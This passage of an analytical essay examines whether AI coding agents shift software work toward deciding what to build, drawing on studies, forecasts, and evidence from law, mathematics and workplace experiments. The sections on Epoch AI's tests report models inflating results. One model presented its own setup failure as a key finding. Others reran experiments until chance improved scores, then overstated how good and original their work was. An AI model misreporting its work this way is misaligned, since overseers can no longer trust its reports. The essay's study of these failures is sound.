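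One objection to Ng's argument is that another stage may hold a team back first. Fung names verification, code review and security as the Claude Code team's bottlenecks, and Leimer names delivery. Product managers are also getting faster. Fung used to summarise customers' feedback by hand every morning, and now has Claude do it automatically. A product manager who can build a prototype may also get an answer from customers without waiting for an engineer.

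Another objection is that more product decisions don't require more product managers. The Claude Code team looks for engineers with a good sense of what users need and for experts in the underlying systems, and cares less about how much code a person can produce. If engineers make more of the product decisions, the company could have the same number of product managers or fewer.

Ng may be right that deciding what to build will limit more teams, but this wouldn't necessarily make colleagues talk more. An engineer who chooses a feature, builds it with an agent and tests it on customers might hardly discuss it with teammates. A company that hires more product managers would probably see more discussion, since the managers would have to agree with each other as well as with the engineers. Vella's point about specialisation is also relevant, because engineers who take on product decisions may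 spend less time on handovers with colleagues and more time talking to customers.

### Junior engineers

Junior engineers now ask agents many of the questions they used to ask colleagues. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. An intern interviewed by Ribeiro and colleagues saw asking AI about basic things as a way to save experienced people's time. The testing team's leader was more worried and felt that people no longer learned as much from each other's experience. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the shift away from project management was larger among developers who were newer to GitHub, had fewer followers or played a less central part in their projects.

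Agents can help newcomers get started. New engineers on the Claude Code team now release code within their first week. One person surveyed by Annunziata and colleagues said their team had given an agent all the documents that a new colleague would otherwise have to read. This could be better than waiting for a busy senior colleague to have time. But a new developer could release a returns page in the first week without learning why the company stores old prices with each invoice, and that knowledge would matter the next time somebody proposed changing invoices.

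*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, about half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished slightly faster on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. People who used the assistant to ask about concepts did much better than people who had it write everything.

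The quiz came straight after a short task, so it can't measure the effects of working this way for a year. The assistant was also a chat tool rather than an agent. An agent that does more of the work could leave people with even less understanding, as the *(Im)Paired Programming* experiment suggests. On the other hand, somebody who spends a year directing agents might learn a lot about design much earlier than they once would have, though neither experiment tested this.

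Juniors may also become less common. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tracked employment by age and occupation in US payroll records. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini found that companies that adopted generative AI employed fewer juniors than comparable companies that hadn't, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

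AI probably explains only part of the decline in junior employment. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and the decline began well before agents could do much of a junior's job. Companies that adopted AI early may also have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors. But if the decline continues, seniors will have fewer questions to answer, even if each remaining junior asks as many as before.

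## Will agents take over the deciding as well?

Agents will probably make many more planning decisions than they do now. People made about 70% of these decisions in the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed. But in tests from late 2026, agents were still much worse at judging what was worth doing than at carrying out a task somebody else had defined. Some writers expect people to keep deciding as much as they do today, while others expect AI to make better decisions than people within a few years. They disagree partly about what agents will be able to do and partly about what people will let them do.

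### Three forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have as much deciding and delivering to do as before, even as models improve. One reason is that competing companies look for an advantage in the decisions AI can't yet make well. They also think new decisions will keep appearing because software keeps getting more complex.

Their other reason is accountability. They think today's AI is so unreliable that a team would risk its own survival by shipping critical code it hadn't fully tested and understood. Even if AI became reliable, people could still choose to keep humans accountable through shared norms, law and policy. Liability laws and industry-specific regulations already do much of this. They compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, who does little of the lifting but keeps the machine under control.

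The competition argument works only while people make some decisions better than AI does. If an AI chose features better than any program manager, the office supplies company couldn't get ahead by having a person choose. It would probably look for a better AI, or better data about its customers. The argument also doesn't apply to decisions that give nobody an advantage. Few customers choose a supplier for the way its invoice export treats deleted invoices, so the company would be willing to leave that decision to an agent that got it right.

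Accountability is a better reason to expect people to stay involved, but people can be accountable for decisions they didn't make, as the head of a company often is. A developer could check and take responsibility for an invoice export even if an agent had chosen the format, the permissions and the time zone. People would then still do much of the work of delivering software but make few of the decisions about it.

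Laurie Voss, who works on AI evaluation, forecasts in *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) that agents will take over nearly everything else within ten years. Voss says the cost of writing code has already collapsed and expects the same for review and maintenance, then for releasing software and making it work for more users. Voss thinks agents are still bad at most of this but sees no structural reason for that to last. In two years, the best models went from fixing about 50% to about 95% of the bugs in benchmarks based on real projects. They now score about 59% on harder benchmarks.

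Voss lists three jobs as "possibly safe": deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making software delightful to use. Voss has seen nobody use an agent to decide what to build, and no attempts to automate defining what counts as good. This is weak evidence that either job is safe, since people may not have tried yet. Some have started, such as the head of engineering for Claude Code, who has Claude summarise customers' feedback.

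Voss also asks how anyone could know what makes software good without asking a human. This argument is better, because customers will always know best whether they like the reorder button. But an agent could ask the questions, for example by interviewing the dental clinic's receptionist about reminders. The receptionist would still supply the answers, but the program manager might have nothing left to do.

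In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Paxton (2026) similarly expects AI to produce more and more of the design documents too, while people choose which problems are worth solving and judge whether the results are good. Paxton's reason is that AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for reaching a clear objective, and most real-world problems don't come with one.

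Others expect AI to take over these decisions as well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

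This forecast is relevant to software because AI researchers also make planning decisions, such as which ideas to test and what result would count as a success. An AI that made these decisions as well as the best researchers could presumably choose between two reminder designs, as long as somebody told it how clinics work.

Many people who expect full automation think AI will speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that this has begun. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would prevent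 more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It's also uncertain whether the acceleration will compound. AI might double the speed of research by writing code and running experiments, then add little more because people still have to choose the experiments. Software teams have the same problem when they write code much faster than they can decide what to build.

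### What agents can't do and what people won't hand over

Suppose the office supplies company has to decide whether customers can return opened printer ink. An agent might be unable to choose a good policy because it can't predict how customers would respond. Or it might be able to choose well, but the company might still want a manager to decide and answer for the cost. A better model would solve the first problem but not the second.

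Missing information can look like a lack of ability. If an agent hasn't been told that accountants need to see cancelled invoices, a more intelligent model may not help. The company could let the agent read the finance team's messages or ask the team questions, but might decide not to for privacy or security reasons. The agent's poor decisions would then result partly from people's choices about what information it can get.

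AI companies keep some decisions for people, probably for both reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy systems. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the same division of work at AI companies in general, although AI also proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects.

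OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so its staff probably still judge the ideas because the models aren't good enough at it yet. But OpenAI writes that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement by AI must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices, so better models wouldn't make that a decision for an agent.

People can also hand over decisions without meaning to. When developers approve a plan they haven't read properly, as several of those interviewed by Felder and colleagues did, the agent has made the decisions even though the developers formally have the final say. A company could therefore require human approval for every plan and still have agents do most of the deciding. Competition would encourage this, since a team that examines every choice will often ship later than one that doesn't. Regulators might prevent it for medical software,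 but they're unlikely to intervene in choices such as where to put a reorder button.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a related objection, that companies won't keep people in control because it costs too much. They reply that stories about badly supervised agents deleting databases spread because such carelessness is unusual. That may be true, but they also describe the lack of data on poorly supervised use as one of the most critical gaps in knowledge about AI.

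### How long a task can agents complete?

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that agents are rapidly becoming more independent. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

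METR's tasks with checkable answers come with a goal and a way to tell whether the agent has reached it, so somebody has already decided what to do and what counts as done. The agent still has to choose an approach, and a long task involves many such choices. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that agents can choose technical approaches, but not that they can decide what to build. A 27-hour horizon doesn't show that an agent could do nearly all of the reorder button project, which took 30 hours by hand, including 8 hours of deciding.

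The trend seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

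Agents do much worse on the work that AI companies give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If the 27-hour horizon applied to this work, they should have completed far more than half. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

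*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google to see how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert scores from another index to get those estimates, so the exact multiples are unreliable. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would keep the success rate down. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that real work is much harder for agents than a test with a clear goal.

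METR's November update also included tasks that required more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first is quite similar to product design, because the model had to work out what METR needed and didn't already have. The second has much less to do with software. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last.

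Some evidence supports Paxton's explanation that training works best where success is easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that progress had sped up on three of four measures. All three concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. The fourth, a test that gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't focused their training on such restricted settings, though it had only about a year of early data for the comparison.

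### Doing Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI also tested models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff marked the results against the standards they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

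Planning a research project is a lot like deciding what software to build. Someone has to choose a worthwhile question, pick a method and define what would count as a result. The models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that people could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

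The graphics tasks were closer to interface design. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one. Models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

A score of 65% doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work alone. Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it, and a person would have had to find the mistakes. The models' marks may also have come from the easier parts.

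The next round, in November, tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 17 points higher for Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference would be a serious weakness in design discussion, because an agent might recommend its own design over a colleague's better one.

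If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month, so the models could reach the employee standard on some of these tasks quite soon. Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Nobody seems to have reserved it for people on principle, which suggests that companies will hand over small decisions as soon as agents make them well enough.

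### Choosing between ideas

In another test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to come up with an idea as well as carry it out. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new way to improve an AI model after its main training. It compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

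GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for its slower training. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better and more original than they were. Newer models had probably seen the paper during training but still didn't fully solve the task, so the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as thinking of it.

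Epoch's task was much harder than most product decisions, since a developer can build a good reorder button without inventing anything or beating a published discovery. The goal was also clearer, because Epoch told the models which scores to improve. The misleading reports matter more for software. If an agent chose a feature, tested it with customers and reported the result, a manager would need to know that it hadn't repeated the test until the numbers looked good.

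*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested judgement more directly. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance (50%) and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below 50%.

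This resembles a team choosing between two designs before building either. But the models were judging the merit of research, which experts often disagree about, and nobody checked the labels by carrying out both proposals. The test also had only 92 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten points either way. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% may just be chance. Still, newer models showed no clear improvement on this test while their time horizons kept doubling.

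Models can also choose for irrelevant reasons. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a larger test with 502 questions about research and engineering. Many models changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. The researchers therefore asked every question in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Under this rule, random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first option would score zero. A developer who asks an agent to choose between the hourly check and creating reminders at booking could ask again with the options reversed.

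None of these tests had an agent choose a feature for real customers and then measured whether the customers used it. The closest tasks were planning Epoch's research and designing evaluations for METR, and models did poorly at both.

### What each forecast predicts

In the earlier session about text-message reminders, the developer made three of the four planning decisions (75%), including the choice of an hourly check.

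If Voss is right, the agent would also choose the hourly check, and the developer's share of the planning decisions would fall to 50%. With full automation, the agent could make all four decisions, asking the receptionist when reminders should go out and choosing the tests. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the developer might no longer decide on the hourly check but might gain a new and more important decision, such as whether the program should offer cancelled appointments to other patients. The developer would then make three of the five planning decisions, or 60%.

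A fall in people's share of decisions therefore wouldn't prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, because people could be making as many decisions as before while agents made more. The time people spend deciding would be a better test of their forecast. None of these writers predicts a figure for planning decisions, so the table's entries are inferences from their forecasts.

| Forecast | People's share of planning decisions | What would count against it |
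| --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | May fall, but people still spend about as much time deciding | Companies let agents choose what to build, spend far less human time on it and do as well as their competitors |
| Voss | Falls for technical approaches, but stays high for what to build and what counts as good | Agents choose features that customers like as much as the ones people choose |
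| Full automation | Falls towards zero, except where people refuse to hand over decisions | Time horizons keep growing for years, but agents remain poor at choosing goals and judging plans |

Voss's forecast fits the 2026 evidence best, at least for the next year or two. Agents are improving fastest at long tasks with a clear goal, and they remain weak at choosing the goal. But Fable 5.2's score on Epoch's tasks is a reason to doubt that this weakness will last ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people will keep the final say on important releases, but people could do so while making far fewer of the decisions that lead up to a release.

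Anthropic could help settle this by publishing monthly figures for the share of planning decisions that people make, split into what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. If Voss is right, people's share of decisions about the approach should fall first. If all three shares fell together, full automation would look more likely, provided that people were still reading the plans they approved.

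A company could also test directly whether agents can choose features. It could give an agent and a program manager the same customer requests, have each choose five features to build, and measure which ones customers still used six months later. If the agent did as well and the company still left the decision to the program manager, it would be doing so out of preference, not because the agent was less able.

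## Does the same shift appear in other knowledge work?

The same shift appears only partly in other knowledge work. In recent mathematics, AI has found the main ideas as well as working them out, and people's work has moved towards checking and explaining. In law, faster drafting may just lead to more drafting. Experiments outside software mostly suggest that people with AI need their colleagues less, although the one that measured meetings found no drop in meeting time.

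### What makes software unusual

Software is digital, so an agent can do the whole job of writing it. Suppose the office supplies company wants to rearrange its warehouse. An agent could draw twenty layouts in an hour, but staff would still need a weekend to move the shelves. Managers can't try ten layouts to see which works best, and a mistake would waste the weekend, so they have as much reason as before to argue about the layout first.

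Automatic tests let a coding agent find and fix many of its own mistakes. No such test exists for a letter to an angry customer, so a person has to read each draft and judge whether it would help. If an agent writes five times as many letters, reviewing them may take up the time saved on writing.

Unlike a signed contract, code is also easy to reverse, even if its consequences sometimes aren't. If the company signs a five-year lease on the wrong warehouse, it can't revert the lease as it would a code change, however quickly an agent drafted it.

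Software teams also record every version of their work, so an agent can read its history and a person can compare two versions line by line. But a sales manager's informal agreement with a large customer may have been made by phone and never written down. Anyone preparing a task for an agent would have to ask the manager about it, as colleagues already do.

Finally, people want more software when it gets cheaper, but a company needs only one set of annual accounts, however little they cost to prepare. If AI halves the preparation time, deciding which unpaid invoices to write off takes up a larger share of its accountant's work but no more hours.

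Narayanan and Kapoor note that software also differs from other fields in having very few regulatory barriers. They expect most other professions to be even better protected from sudden job losses. Regulatory barriers could also slow any shift towards deciding, because they would require people to keep doing some work that an agent could do.

Few fields match software on all of these.

| | Mathematics | Lawsuits | New household products |
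| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital output | Yes | Documents only | Ideas and designs only |
| Automatic tests | Yes, for proofs in a form a computer can check | No | Few, since most products need physical trials |
| Easy reversal | Mostly | Rarely, once a document is filed | Until manufacturing begins |
| Recorded versions | Usually | For documents, but not for conversations | Partly |
| Demand that grows as prices fall | Yes, but people have limited time to understand results | Yes, though more documents may not help either side | Limited by factories and shop shelves |

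### Other professions using Claude Code

Anthropic's June 2026 study also compared occupations, using Claude Code sessions that added or changed at least one line of code. Sessions by people in software and related jobs ended in verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group on verified success, and managers did slightly better than the software group.

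Managers may be good at directing an agent because they are used to directing people. But they may also be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted, which can count as evidence of success. Software workers and everyone else both improved over the seven months, and the gap between them stayed at five points.

These results show that people in many professions can direct coding, but not that AI has reorganised those professions. If a lawyer has Claude write a script that finds missing clauses in a folder of contracts, the session counts under law. The script might save an afternoon of reading, but the lawyer may still advise clients, negotiate and go to court as before, and the comparison includes none of that work. A study of reorganisation would have to measure how a firm's lawyers divided their week before and after they started using agents.

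The groups may also have attempted different tasks. A software engineer might be changing a large program that thousands of people use, while an accountant wants a script for one spreadsheet. Equal success rates wouldn't mean that either could do the other's task. Anthropic inferred occupations from clues in the transcripts, such as file names and vocabulary, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions. Lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are also probably not typical lawyers.

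Anthropic suggests that if people outside software account for a growing share of successful coding sessions, making software could become an ordinary part of work in every field. Narayanan and Kapoor think specialists in other fields are unlikely to replace software engineers. They write that people had similar hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but the real barrier was having enough skill to make good decisions and answer for the result, rather than learning the syntax.

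The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone kept using the code. A lawyer could succeed in every session and still be unable to keep a program running for a firm of 500 people, though that may not matter for a script that only its author uses.

### Law

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes what lawyers produce, such as contracts and court filings, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute. AI can make the documents much cheaper without making the results cheaper. This resembles the gap between code and releases, but some of the causes differ.

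One cause is regulation. In the United States, people without a licence can't apply legal knowledge to somebody's particular circumstances. A non-profit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people respond to debt collection lawsuits using a form with boxes to tick. A federal judge protected the scheme, but an appeals court overturned that decision. An AI tool that gave the same help might also break the law, and better models wouldn't remove that risk.

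Another cause is that both sides of a lawsuit can use AI. Suppose the office supplies company sues a manufacturer over a batch of faulty printers, and each side's lawyers spend 60 hours drafting, 20 reading the other side's documents and 20 deciding on strategy with the client. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of drafting.

| | Drafting | Reading | Deciding on strategy | Total | Strategy's share |
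| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| With AI, same number of documents | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 29% |
| With AI, twice as many documents | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 17% |

If both sides write the same amount as before, strategy takes up a larger share of the work, as in software. If each side writes twice as much to outdo the other, strategy's share falls, and the company pays for more hours with about the same chance of winning. AI could speed up the reading too, but each side could respond by writing still more. By contrast, when a software team doubles its features, some customers probably benefit.

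Curl and colleagues compare this to what happened when documents became digital. Before a trial, each side must give the other relevant documents, a process called discovery. Computer search made each document easier to find, but there were far more documents to search, and lawyers could overwhelm their opponents with them. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the two sides produced more than 1,000 pages in discovery for every page shown at trial. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is too limited to show what digitisation caused.

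American merger agreements have grown too, from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. Some of the extra pages may deal with real risks, but somebody at each company has to understand those pages, and an agent that drafts 50 more clauses in a minute gives that person more to read.

Judges' time also limits how many lawsuits can be decided. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. They think people should stay involved in deciding cases, and they describe this as a view about what is right, not a forecast.

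The closest match to software work is in-house legal work. Curl and colleagues expect in-house lawyers to spend less time on legal tasks and more on understanding what the business needs, which would probably involve talking more with colleagues. The evidence is mostly about expectations. In a 2024 Thomson Reuters survey, which predates today's agents, 42% of legal professionals expected to spend more time on work requiring judgement over the next five years.

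Work with no opponent should also follow the pattern in software more closely. Curl and colleagues give estate planning as an example. If AI drafts a will in minutes, nobody has a reason to respond with a longer one, so the lawyer can spend the saved time asking what the client wants.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has most of the features that make software suitable for agents, and on some problems AI has taken over more of the thinking. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades.

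The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They then carefully verified, simplified and clarified the work.

Here AI made the most important planning decision, the choice of approach. It probably helped that mathematicians had long agreed on what an answer would have to do, so nobody needed to ask a customer what was required. People mostly handled delivery, which meant making sure the result was right and that others could follow it.

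The division isn't always so uneven. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on another network problem, Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm and a result on how hard the problem is. The researchers simplified both, replaced one part of the algorithm with another method and connected the hardness result to earlier work. They also wrote the paper, verified the results and took full responsibility for them.

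People still often choose the question, sometimes after hearing it from someone else. Scientific American describes two teams that submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, both crediting GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. A member of each team had heard the question earlier that month at the Simons Institute, a research centre for the theory of computing. The conversation was more productive because it started two projects, but that doesn't mean mathematicians have more such conversations.

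Understanding the answers may now take longer than finding them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers can't solve even approximately. A computer had checked this proof, but as Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day, almost no human understood any of the new proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper with its proof impossible to read without AI's help.

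A software team can ship a feature that passes its tests even if nobody understands all of its code, though that is risky. Mathematicians usually want to know why something is true, so a correct proof that nobody understands leaves much of the job undone. They may well spend more time discussing proofs with each other as a result, but that would be discussion of finished work, not of what to work on or how to approach it. These accounts also don't include how many hours anyone spent, so we can't tell from them whether the total rose.

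### Radiology and translation

Employment in two other fields suggests that AI can do much of a task without eliminating the job. Lichtenberg reports that radiologists have adopted AI while their employment has risen. He writes that translators still have steady work years after machine translation approached human quality, because there is no limit to how much text people could translate. He gives no figures for either field.

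Narayanan and Kapoor write that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. Others, such as the telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped needing their services.

None of this is evidence that people spend more time deciding. A translator who once wrote each sentence might now correct a machine's draft all day and have even less reason to talk to anyone. A hospital could hire more radiologists because doctors order more scans. To learn whether either job has changed in the way software engineers say theirs has, researchers would need to know how translators and radiologists spend their hours.

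### Experiments on working together

Three large experiments tested how AI affects collaboration outside software. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi et al., 2025) studied product development at Procter & Gamble. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) had people make advertisements. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe et al., 2025) recorded how office workers used their time.

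| Study | Date of experiment | Participants | AI tool | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 791 professionals at one company | Generative AI assistant | People alone or in pairs, with or without AI |
| Ju and Aral | October 2024 | 2,234 people recruited online | Agent based on GPT-4o | People paired with a person or with the agent |
| Dillon and colleagues | September 2023 to October 2024 | 7,137 employees of 66 large firms | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Employees with or without access |

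At Procter & Gamble, people spent a working day on real problems from their own part of the business, either alone or in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. According to the published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, people working alone with AI produced solutions as good as those from pairs without it.

Orrell's *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI* reports effect sizes from the 2025 working paper, which covered 776 of the participants. Compared with people working alone without AI, individuals with AI produced solutions that were 0.37 standard deviations better in quality, and pairs with AI produced solutions that were 0.39 better, so adding a human partner made almost no difference to the average when people had AI.

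One reason to pair researchers with commercial staff is that each group supplies what the other lacks. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed more balanced ideas. At the office supplies company, a developer planning the returns page might similarly ask an agent, instead of someone in sales, how customers would react.

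This is fairly strong evidence that AI can replace some discussion between colleagues, at least early in a project. But the day ended with a proposal, before anybody had to agree on a budget, make the product or persuade shops to stock it. The researchers also found that AI mainly improved people's ideas, not their ability to choose between them. Human judgement still helped with the choice, so a company with many more good ideas might need to spend longer discussing which to pursue.

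In Ju and Aral's experiment, people worked with either another person or an AI agent and had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could write text, choose pictures and send messages. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human, but nearly 95% of those working with the agent guessed correctly.

People paired with the agent sent 56% more messages than people paired with another person, and the share of messages about the task was 24% higher, so task messages roughly doubled (1.56 × 1.24 ≈ 1.9). Discussion appears to have increased a lot if conversations with agents count, but many of the messages were instructions, such as asking for a picture of a professional at a desk. Two people were more likely to debate a choice, such as whether blue or green would look better. People with an AI partner had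 no human partner, so this experiment can't show whether members of a team with agents would talk more or less among themselves.

People working with the agent made about six advertisements each, compared with about four per person in human pairs. A human pair therefore made about eight, more than one person with an agent, but used twice as much human time. Both people in a human pair had to confirm each advertisement, which probably slowed them down. Ju and Aral didn't test people working alone, so they can't say how much the agent added to one person's output.

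People paired with an agent produced better text but worse pictures than people paired with each other. Ju and Aral suggest that two people may have chosen better pictures because they could disagree until they found one both liked. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X, the two groups' work performed about equally well. People with agents also produced more similar text, which could be a disadvantage for a company that wanted to stand out.

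Dillon and colleagues measured ordinary work over six months instead of a single task. They randomly gave some employees Copilot, which can summarise and draft emails and take notes in video meetings. Access reduced time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. Employees who used Copilot in at least half the weeks saved about 3.6 hours a week, 31% of the 11.7 hours they had typically spent on email. They replied to about as many conversations as before, so they seem to have handled the same correspondence faster.

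Time in video meetings didn't change significantly. For regular users, it rose by an estimated 11 minutes a week, with a margin of error from a fall of about two minutes to a rise of about 24. The experiment gives no sign that AI shortened meetings, though it didn't cover in-person conversations.

Meetings still became a larger share of people's communication time. Employees had spent about 5.2 hours a week in video meetings, or 31% of their combined time on email and meetings. If email time falls by 3.6 hours a week and meeting time stays the same, that share rises to 39%.

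Dillon and colleagues think meetings didn't change because an employee can change how they answer email alone, but needs coworkers to agree before shortening a team meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Results were similar for those with more such colleagues, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. Once a whole team has AI, its meetings could get shorter, or people could use them to discuss more. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although a finding of no change in meetings does little to promote it.

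All three experiments used tools much weaker than the agents of late 2026. No newer experiment outside software seems to have given agents to whole teams and measured how much the members talk. Two studies from this year cover parts of the question.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) gave people descriptions of AI use at work, then asked whether they would seek help from colleagues. They were less inclined to do so when they imagined using AI for work tasks. The study measured intentions rather than behaviour, but the result matches what Anthropic's engineers said about taking their questions to Claude first.

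*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) found a reason some discussion might grow. Participants could get further alone with AI, so they increasingly needed to plan times to check with each other. Otherwise, a marketing manager at the office supplies company could finish a campaign for a product that the buying team had decided to drop. One participant now gets most of a colleague's thinking by talking to them and asks AI to explain the rest, so they still talk but skip details they would once have had to go through together.
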